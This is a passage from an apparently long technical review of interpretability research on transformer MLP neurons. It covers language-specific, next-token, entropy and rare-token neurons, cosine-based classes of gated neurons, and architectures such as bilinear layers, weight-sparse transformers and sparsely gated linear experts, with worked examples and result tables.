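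Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 such neurons in that model, including 6,082 for French, 5,153 for Chinese and only 836 for English. The second layer contained about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the numbers rose again toward the output. They propose that the early neurons convert each language into a shared representation and the late ones convert it back into that language's tokens.

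This seems to conflict with the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found mostly in the middle layers of Pythia. But the searches used different models and measures. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the single neuron that best separated French from other text, and that neuron could be in a middle layer even if there are thousands in the outer layers.

Tang and colleagues tested what each language's neurons do by setting their activations to zero and having GPT-4 grade the model's answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

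| Neurons switched off in Llama-2-70B | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language got their lowest grade when that language's own neurons were switched off, but sometimes only by a small margin. For example, switching off the Spanish neurons damaged French answers almost as badly as switching off the French ones. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) likewise found that languages of the same family share more of these neurons.

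With its Chinese neurons turned off, the model jumbled traditional Chinese characters and English in its answer to a question about climbing Everest, but the answer was still about standing on the summit. Raising the activation of its Indonesian neurons to their usual level increased the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 percent, but barely changed the quality of the answers.

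This is the closest any of these experiments comes to studying single neurons, because the researchers selected the neurons individually. But they switched the neurons off in sets of up to several thousand, so we don't know what each one contributes. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that these neurons don't help a model apply what it learned in one language to another, so they seem to matter more for producing a language than for learning across languages.

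More recent models seem to have a similar arrangement. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) maps the neurons of 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.8-27B. It reports neurons for languages in the outer layers, for topics further in, and for abstract patterns such as tipping points in the middle. Gemma 4 was a partial exception because it had this structure only in its first layers.

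Nordfors doesn't explain how he assigned neurons to these categories, which makes the maps hard to assess. His main evidence is a set of selected examples in which he switched off 40,000 to 53,000 neurons at a time. In one, Qwen3.8-27B could no longer identify a tipping point in a text about collapsing ecosystems but could still identify the subject as ecology. Its output also described the text as nonsense, so the damage may have gone beyond that one concept. Nordfors says that most neurons contribute to several patterns, and that the set of neurons, rather than the single neuron, separates a pattern from a topic.

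### Plural without singular

Grammatical number is a more limited kind of meaning with a visible effect on the output, since a model continuing "the men in the park" has to choose "are" over "is". Dai and colleagues' method had found a neuron in BERT for plural determiners, but switching it off rarely changed the model's choices.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) instead trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of every attention and MLP layer in Pythia-70M. They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing the plural features at the subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural verbs. The corresponding singular features had less influence.

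They conclude that the model marks plural and represents singular by the absence of that mark, instead of storing two opposite values. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the features were narrower than their labels suggest. One responded to plural nouns for people, such as "children", and another affected the verb only when other words separated the subject from the verb. Other features activated on plural nouns, but changing them did not affect the verb. A researcher who looked only at what activates a feature would have counted those as part of the mechanism too.

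## What neurons write to the output, 2023 to 2026

The inputs that activate a unit don't determine its effect on the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, found features that responded to plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. Beginning in 2023, several groups sorted neurons by their output weights instead of their top-activating examples. Some of the neurons they found promote one token in many unrelated contexts, and others make the model more or less confident without favoring any token.

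### Neurons that promote one token

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Miller and Neo described a neuron in GPT-2 Large that raises the score of "an". To write "an apple", a model has to output "an" first, so the neuron must respond to signs of a word that isn't in the text yet. Miller and Neo identified the neuron by its output weights and by how closely its activation tracked the prediction of "an". It could be hard to interpret from its top-activating examples alone, because the words before "an" have little in common.

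In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what activates these neurons, which they called next-token neurons. They scored each neuron by the largest dot product between its output weights and any token's embedding, and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most.

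They then measured how much each attention head contributed to a neuron's input. Since the residual stream is a sum, this contribution is roughly the dot product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights. They called a head active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average.

Different heads often activated the same neuron in different contexts. For example, one neuron promotes "number", and one head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", while another activates it before identification numbers, as in "passport number". The neuron's output can be described in one word, although its top-activating examples might suggest that it is polysemantic, since they include both music charts and passports.

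Such clear cases may not be typical. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each attention head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Switching off a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive, but the effect was small. They suggest that other heads active in the same contexts may make up for the loss.

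### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues, who had run the sparse probing study, searched whole models for such output patterns in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They expected neurons that appear in every training run to be easier to interpret than neurons that depend on the random starting weights. They ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, on the same 100 million tokens and measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other models. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons consistently had a close match in the other models.

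They also looked at how a neuron's direct logit effects are distributed over the vocabulary. If z is the list of these effects, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its kurtosis is

Kurt(z) = average of (z_i − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Kurtosis is high if a neuron's effects on a few tokens lie far from its effects on the rest. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a neuron that raises one token by 1 and doesn't change the others has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron that raises half of the tokens by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of 1.

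| Type | Distribution of logit effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, with the extreme tokens raised | Raises years such as 1850 |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, with the extreme tokens lowered | Lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance, with large groups of tokens on either side | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest |

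Gerstner and Schütze, who later built on this classification, write that suppression neurons seem to fire when a token from their set is plausible but not certain.

High kurtosis indicates that a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens, but not whether those tokens share a meaning, as years do, or just a piece of spelling, as tokens with a parenthesis do. So kurtosis can't distinguish token neurons from concept neurons.

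### Neurons for confidence and frequency

Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is in its predictions with almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons have unusually large output weights that point in directions the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. They affect confidence through the final normalization step, which divides the whole residual stream by its size.

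For example, suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0), normalization rescales it to length 5, and the logits of two tokens are its first two coordinates. The stream already has length 5, so the logits are 4 and 3, and the first token gets 73 percent of the probability. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the stream becomes (4, 3, 12), which has length 13. After rescaling, the logits are 1.54 and 1.15. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 60 percent, so the prediction is less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in a range of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

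They also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If such a neuron adds 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit, it doubles a token's probability relative to a token a thousand times rarer. This moves the prediction toward the one a model would make if it knew only how common each token is. Subtracting the same amounts moves the prediction away from it.

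Entropy neurons and frequency neurons are neither token neurons nor concept neurons on the output side. No set of tokens describes what an entropy neuron does, and its list of top tokens would probably look like noise. A frequency neuron affects the whole vocabulary, and its top tokens would be alike only in being frequent or rare. A researcher who had only these lists might well call both neurons polysemantic.

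Liu, Wang and Li extended this work to rare words in *Emergent Specialization* (2025). They studied the last MLP layer of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the average absolute change in loss, using only correctly spelled English words of below-median frequency. In Pythia-410M, 1.7 percent of the layer's neurons formed a plateau of high influence. The influence of the next 11 percent or so fell as a power of their rank, and the remaining 87.4 percent had very little influence. The plateau emerged gradually during training.

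Liu and colleagues call the influential neurons rare token neurons, and divide them into those that boost rare words and those that suppress them. But they measured influence only on rare words, so the ranking alone doesn't show that these neurons specialize in rare words. A neuron that influences every word, as an entropy neuron might, would also rank highly.

They also describe the neurons as a coordinated group, citing an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with about 0.03 for random neurons. The evidence for coordination is weak, however, because the correlations in the paper's appendix are much lower. In Pythia-410M, they average 0.036 among boosting neurons, 0.052 among suppressing neurons and 0.007 among random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, neither group is more correlated than random neurons are.

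Even a neuron that consistently promotes rare words does not represent a concept in the usual sense, because those words share a low frequency in the training data rather than a meaning.

### Three weight vectors and four sign cases

A gated neuron takes two readings of the stream, with the input weights w_gate and w_in. If its output weights are w_out, it adds this vector to the stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

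Both readings can be positive or negative, which gives four cases. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28, so a neuron with a weakly negative gate reading still writes a little, with the opposite sign. With ReLU, a negative gate reading would switch the neuron off, leaving only two cases.

Here is an example adapted from Gerstner and Schütze. Let the first coordinate of the stream represent the prediction "review", the second the expectation of a verb, and the third some related words, such as "critique". Let the neuron's weights be

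w_in = (1, 0, 0), w_gate = (0, 1, 0), w_out = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

If a verb is likely and "review" is already a candidate, the stream might be (3, 2, 0). The gate reading is 2, and Swish(2) is 1.76. The other reading is 3, so the activation is 5.28, and the neuron adds (3.17, 0, 4.23) to the stream. This strengthens "review" and adds the related words. The table shows how the "review" coordinate changes in all four cases.

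| Gate reading | Other reading | Activation | Change to "review" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | +3.17 | Strengthens "review" |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −3.17 | Pushes the stream further from "review" |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | −0.48 | Weakens "review" |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | +0.48 | Weakens the evidence against "review" |

So the same neuron amplifies what it reads when the gate is open and slightly reduces it when the gate is closed.

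### Classes based on cosines

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosines between their weight vectors, and treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Their method doesn't require running the model on text, and it assigns every neuron to a class, whereas the classification in *Universal Neurons* covers only 1 to 5 percent of neurons.

| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate also lines up with w_out | w_gate does not |
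|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Only the size of the cosine between w_gate and w_out matters, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of that cosine without changing the neuron's behavior. The neuron in the example has cosines of 0.6 and 0, so it belongs to the conditional enrichment class.

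Gerstner and Schütze looked at one neuron of each class in the last layers of OLMo-7B. The enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the residual stream already predicts it, for instance on the line break after an e-book's description. The conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well" after "Oh". The orthogonal output neuron promotes "there" on phrases such as "here or", where a word for a place would fit.

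They then classified every neuron in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, 25 percent of neurons write in a direction similar or opposite to one they read, and the share reaches 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. Chance can't explain these figures, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to zero.

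More than 80 percent of those neurons in the Llama model are conditional enrichment neurons. This class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while depletion and proportional change are more common in the last few layers.

The cosines are rarely close to 1 or −1, so these neurons usually write something related to what they read instead of an exact copy. A neuron that reads "Ireland" might write "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle layers use such neurons to add related information to a word's representation, and that later neurons remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They haven't tested this by switching neurons off.

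### When the class and the behavior disagree

The class of a neuron can be a poor guide to what it does on real text. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that records how often each of the four sign combinations occurs and shows the top examples for each. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a depletion neuron in its last layer. The neuron's output weights point toward "again", while both its input vectors point away from "again".

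When the gate reading is positive and the other is negative, the neuron makes "again" less likely, and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both readings are positive, the examples have no obvious pattern. The pattern is clearest when both are negative, which happens when "again" is already a likely next word, as after "once". Swish is then slightly negative, so the activation is slightly positive and the neuron makes "again" more likely. A neuron classified as depletion based on its weights therefore reinforces its token in the case that is easiest to interpret.

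These activations are much smaller than the neuron's others, so an ordinary list of top-activating examples would not have included them. However, this is a single hand-picked neuron.

Neurons whose output opposes their input are also distributed differently across the layers of older models. Gerstner and Schütze report that they are mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, whereas gated models have more of them near the end. To study such neurons, Oh, Ahn and Yu trained GeLU models of up to 405 million parameters (*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, 2026). In the largest model, the output of 83 percent of neurons opposed their input, compared with half before training.

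To check whether training produces this pairing, Oh and colleagues shuffled which output vector belonged to which neuron. The trained pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled versions on a statistic that measures how closely the layer's inputs and outputs mirror each other. When they shuffled the output vectors partway through training and then continued training, each one turned toward the vector that its new neuron had in the undisturbed run. The opposition didn't develop when they trained on text with the tokens in random order. They leave open why training produces the opposition.

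They also calculate how a neuron's activation would change if the residual stream moved slightly, average this over many inputs, and compare the resulting direction with the output weights, rather than taking a plain cosine of weights. In their small and medium GeLU models, the result has the same sign as that cosine for 96 to 99 percent of neurons. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated, neurons appear to amplify what they read when judged by their weights, but the average over real inputs shows the opposite.

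A likely explanation comes from the third row of the sign table. A neuron whose gate is closed most of the time usually weakens its input slightly, even if it strongly amplifies that input on the rare occasions when the gate is open. The enrichment that Gerstner and Schütze found in early-middle layers may therefore describe what neurons do when they are most active rather than what they do on average. Gerstner and other colleagues returned to these questions in a September 2026 paper on what they now call weakening neurons.

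### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary directions

If a neuron has several unrelated effects, its list of top tokens mixes them together. In April 2026, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva proposed a method for separating them, called ROTATE, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. ROTATE searches using only the weights, without running the model.

The method relies on kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, earlier work had identified neurons whose output weights each promote one concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore looked for high-kurtosis directions close to a neuron's weight vector w. They rotate w into a new vector v, and U is the unembedding matrix. Training minimizes

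L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards directions that strongly affect only a few tokens, and the second penalizes moving away from w. Only the second term keeps v related to the neuron, because the "rotation" is a reflection, which can turn w into any vector of the same length.

Each run gives one direction, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel. They find others by hiding the tokens that stand out most in the channel and repeating the search, 50 times per weight vector. A combination of the channels reconstructs the original weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

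They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both tuned to follow instructions. To test what they call faithfulness, they had a language model describe each channel, then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fit. To test completeness, they took texts that strongly activate the neuron, found the channel most aligned with each text, and had a language model try to pick that channel's description out of five.

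They compared the channels with sparse autoencoder features that align with the same weights. The table gives the better of two autoencoder baselines.

| Score | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
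| Completeness: channels | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness: random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The channels do better than the autoencoders everywhere, although the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. About half of the channels in Gemma still failed the faithfulness test.

The group also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell to near zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and barely changed on others. The method partly guarantees this result, because the group assigned each text to the channel most aligned with it, so removing that channel tends to remove the largest part of the neuron's input. They also had the model describe the neuron's output weights in words. After they removed a channel, that channel's top tokens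 appeared 87 to 90 percent less often in the descriptions. Removing a different channel made those tokens appear slightly more often on average.

In a more informative comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels of each of 150 Llama neurons into whole-neuron descriptions, with separate ones for positive and negative activations. A language model judged whether these descriptions explained why a neuron fired on a given text better than descriptions based on top-activating examples did. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the channel descriptions were preferred in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons with a strong example-based method. On the strongest activations, they were nearly tied with a simpler method that combined top examples and top tokens. So the weights seem to contain information about weaker activations that top examples miss.

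The number of channels ROTATE finds in a neuron doesn't measure how many meanings the neuron has. The researchers choose how many searches to run, and they hide the tokens already found, so each search has to return something new. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder's size. ROTATE also searches only for effects on a few tokens, so it isn't suited to entropy neurons or neurons that track position.

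### Where the vocabulary is a poor guide

Several of these methods compare a neuron's weights with vectors for tokens. This works best for neurons near the output, because few later layers can change what they write.

The assumption that a neuron's directions correspond to tokens can fail in earlier layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the bottom two layers erase the input token and store its information in directions that don't correspond to tokens. A neuron that reads or writes such a direction could have a clear function and still produce a meaningless list of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues found that ROTATE outscored a random baseline in early, middle and late layers, with the largest gains in the middle and late ones.

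Oh and colleagues estimated how many neurons a vocabulary reading can describe. In three training runs of their 405-million-parameter model, they measured each neuron's effect on the logits at tokens where it fired. They counted an effect as visible if it exceeded a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Only one neuron in twelve had a visible effect, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten wrote against the direction that had activated them and influenced neurons in later layers instead.

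The figure of one in twelve suggests that most neurons affect the output mainly through later layers. Token lists may still be useful for the other eleven, because the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and many small effects on the same token can add up. The figure also comes from a small model without gated neurons.

Even near the output, the sign of the activation matters. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that, in gated models, nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations, so the tokens they promote are at the bottom of their ranked token lists.

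## Architectures built for readable neurons after SoLU, 2023 to 2026

A gated neuron's weights are hard to interpret because their effect changes with the sign and size of the gate reading. Some researchers responded by changing the layer itself, as Elhage and colleagues had done with SoLU. The newer designs simplify the nonlinearity, set most of the weights to zero, or let only a few neurons fire on each token.

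### Bilinear layers

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits a 2023 note by Lee Sharkey with the idea that gated layers would be easier to interpret without an activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned this idea into a method for reading a layer from its weights, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They drop the Swish function, so the activation of neuron i is simply the product of its two readings:

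h_i = (w_gate,i · x) × (w_in,i · x)

Everything the layer computes is now a weighted sum of products of two stream coordinates. To see what it writes in one output direction u, such as a token's column of the unembedding matrix, let c_i be the dot product of u and neuron i's output weights. The total along u is

Σ_i c_i (w_gate,i · x)(w_in,i · x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_i c_i w_gate,i w_in,iᵀ

The entry of Q in row j and column k is the weight of the product x_j x_k. Each output coordinate has its own such matrix, and together the matrices form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that completely describes the layer.

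Since x_j x_k equals x_k x_j, only the sum of the two matching entries of Q matters. We can replace both with their average, which makes Q symmetric and leaves the output unchanged. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e_m with real eigenvalues λ_m, so

xᵀQx = Σ_m λ_m (e_m · x)²

Each term depends on how far the stream points along a single direction, and the eigenvalue determines whether this raises or lowers the output.

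Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. The first is positive if the current token is a negation such as "not". The second is positive if the model predicts a negative word such as "bad", and negative if it predicts a positive one. A neuron with gate weights (1, 0) and input weights (0, 1) adds the product of the two coordinates to the score of "good". Its matrix Q has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the symmetric version has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are e₁ = (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue ½, and e₂ = (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −½.

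| Stream | Situation | Term from e₁ | Term from e₂ | Change to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | "not", with no expectation | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | "bad" is likely, with no negation | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | "not" where "bad" was likely | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| (2, −2) | "not" where a positive word was likely | 0 | −4 | −4 |

If only one property is present, the two terms are equal and cancel, so the score changes only when both are present. Because of the squares, the stream (−2, −2) would also raise "good" by 4, so an eigenvector contributes the same amount for a direction and its opposite.

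Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. In this circuit, which the researchers picked by hand, one feature fires on "not", "never" and "wasn't" and promotes words like "good" and "safe" where the model had favored negative words. The feature's matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The two terms alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

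The feature is token-level on the input side, because it needs a negation token, but it also depends on the sentiment of the expected word, which many tokens can express. It is not a neuron. In a deep model, the unembedding reveals little about what a middle layer writes, so the group took its output directions from a sparse autoencoder. The method therefore still depends on a dataset, even though the eigenvectors come from the weights.

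The eigenvectors also don't depend on how the layer divides the computation among its neurons. For example, one neuron could square half the sum of the coordinates and another could subtract the square of half their difference. Together they would compute the same function as the single neuron in the example above, with the same Q. A bilinear layer can therefore be readable in this sense even if no individual neuron is. The group didn't test whether individual neurons were readable.

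In three language models with up to 335 million parameters, the researchers found that a single eigenvector predicted the activation of an active autoencoder feature with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features exceeded 0.75. But these figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained one 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of its quality improved only slightly. The results also don't show that each eigenvector has a single meaning. The researchers don't guarantee this, and they expect that forcing the eigenvectors to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret when many of them matter.

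The clearest eigenvectors come from small image classifiers. For the handwritten digit 5, two of them respond to the horizontal stroke at the top and two to the lower part. In a classifier trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting. The researchers used these pixels to build a mask that made the classifier mistake other digits for the one they had chosen.

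Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU. In six-layer models trained on the same number of stories, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6 percent less data to reach the same loss. But bilinear layers are slightly faster to compute, so with equal training time the difference in loss fell to 0.001.

The group also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama. They replaced Swish with z · sigmoid(βz) and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0, where the function becomes z/2. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept Swish, and the gap was still shrinking. They don't report trying to interpret the converted model.

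### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to remove even this small cost. They put a function back on the gate but chose one meant to preserve the bilinear layer's eigenvectors. With z as the gate reading, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS) is

SQS(z) = (z − c · sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|)

With c set to 0.01 and λ to 0.5, the function is close to z for small readings, so the layer behaves almost like a bilinear one. The function shrinks larger readings, so 1 becomes 0.66, 4 becomes 1.33, and no output can exceed 2. This is meant to prevent the very large values and gradients that can occur when a layer multiplies two readings.

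Unlike Swish, SQS treats positive and negative readings symmetrically, so the four sign cases of a gated neuron reduce to the ordinary rule for multiplying signs (except for readings below 0.01, where subtracting c reverses the sign). This should make the weights a better guide to what a neuron does. But the matrix Q no longer describes the layer exactly. At a gate reading of 4, the neuron's activation is a third of the value Q gives, so how accurate the eigenvectors are depends on how large the readings are on real text.

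Abohwo and Mosen tested the eigenvectors only on classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The most important eigenvectors looked like digits and clothes, and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear classifier. This is good evidence that training finds similar weights in both designs, at least for images.

For language, they report only performance, in four-layer models trained on TinyStories.

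| Gate function | Final loss on TinyStories | Final loss on clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| SQS | 1.9020 | 0.389 |
| ReLU | 1.9021 | 0.532 |
| SwiGLU | 1.9042 | 0.361 |
| GeLU | 1.9061 | 0.360 |
| None (bilinear) | 1.9065 | 0.567 |

SQS clearly improves on the bilinear layer for images. On stories, the five functions are within 0.005 of each other, and only the image results are averages of several runs, so the ranking for stories may be due to chance. The sample stories from all five models are barely coherent, which suggests that the models were too small or too briefly trained for us to learn much about language from them. Nobody looked at what the models' neurons respond to, so we don't know whether SQS produces token neurons or concept neurons.

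### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept an ordinary GPT-2-style architecture with GeLU neurons but restricted its weights. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

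A neuron in a weight-sparse transformer can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates or using more neurons for it than necessary. It also gives the stream a privileged basis, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make many more weights nonzero. Individual coordinates can therefore acquire meanings.

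To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token, with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those found in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

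The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. Suppose the code opens a string with a double quotation mark.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One writes a signal that is positive for either type of quotation mark. The other writes a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the signal for any quotation mark to find the opening mark.
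3. The head copies the signal for the type of mark to the current position, where it raises the score of a double mark. A negative signal would raise the score of a single mark.

Both neurons are token neurons on the input side, although one responds to what two tokens have in common. The parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the parts on ordinary code, only some had exactly one meaning.

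A circuit for counting brackets represents something closer to a concept. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the model uses the average as a measure of how deeply the current list is nested. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which suggested that the model would misjudge the nesting in long lists. It did begin to close very long nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a plausible description of the circuit.

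However, attention performs most of the computation in this description, which leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels that also belong to the circuit. The researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to study. They say that concepts in more complex tasks often remain spread over several units that also have other functions. They didn't count how many neurons represent tokens and how many represent concepts.

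*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have meanings too, using one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed two kinds of check, and far fewer did in the ordinary models. Since a weight connects two units, this is evidence that the connections are readable, but it doesn't show how many neurons represent tokens or concepts.

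Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its circuits, but the group had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

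"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (Gao et al., 2025) suggests using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons after "while True" had a weaker effect. These tests show that a readable signal in one model can correspond to a direction in another, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

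### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Sparsity doesn't have to be this expensive if a model can skip the parts it isn't using. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, which are common in large models, contain many separate MLPs and send each token through only a few of them. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each of these MLPs to a single neuron and removes its activation function. A small gating network scores all the neurons, selects those with the highest scores, and uses each score as a weight g_i:

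MLP(x) = Σ g_i (w_in,i · x) w_out,i

The sum covers only the selected neurons, eight in each of 16 parallel groups. The scores are linear functions of the residual stream, so each selected neuron multiplies two such functions, as in a bilinear layer. In a layer with 10,000 neurons per group, each token uses 128 of 160,000 neurons, or 0.08 percent.

Scoring so many neurons would normally take a lot of computation. The gating network instead computes two lists of 100 numbers for each group and assigns each neuron one number from each list, which gives 10,000 combinations.

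The design should help interpretability because, once the weights g_i are fixed, the layer is a linear map built from a few neurons. Researchers can see which units are active without training a sparse autoencoder. The selected neurons and their weights also identify what the layer does to a token, so researchers can compare two tokens by comparing their weights.

Schug compared the design with GeLU, SwiGLU and two kinds of MoE layer in models of up to 4 billion parameters. He trained several model sizes of each type at the same four compute budgets, between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. He reports that the new layer improved perplexity across the budgets, though he also describes the results more cautiously as competitive.

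In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, removing the activation function lowered perplexity to 18.2, compared with 20.6 with Swish and 21.1 with ReLU. Equal computation doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips run dense layers much more efficiently. Schug doesn't claim that his models train faster, and even his largest compute budget is tiny compared with those of commercial models.

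He studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. In its second layer, tokens clustered by their weights g_i. One cluster contained forms of "be", others contained punctuation, and characters' names lay close to pronouns. He then took tokens from a sentence about a dog called Max and searched other stories for the tokens with the most similar weights in the third layer. The closest matches for "had" were all "had". For "dog", they included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and for "Max" they were mostly other names. The matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it.

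Some sets of neurons therefore seem to represent a token, and others a category such as animals or characters. Schug didn't examine what single neurons respond to. The gating network makes some combinations more likely, because neurons that share one of their two numbers tend to be active together. A control with random gating weights would help show how much of the clustering comes from training.

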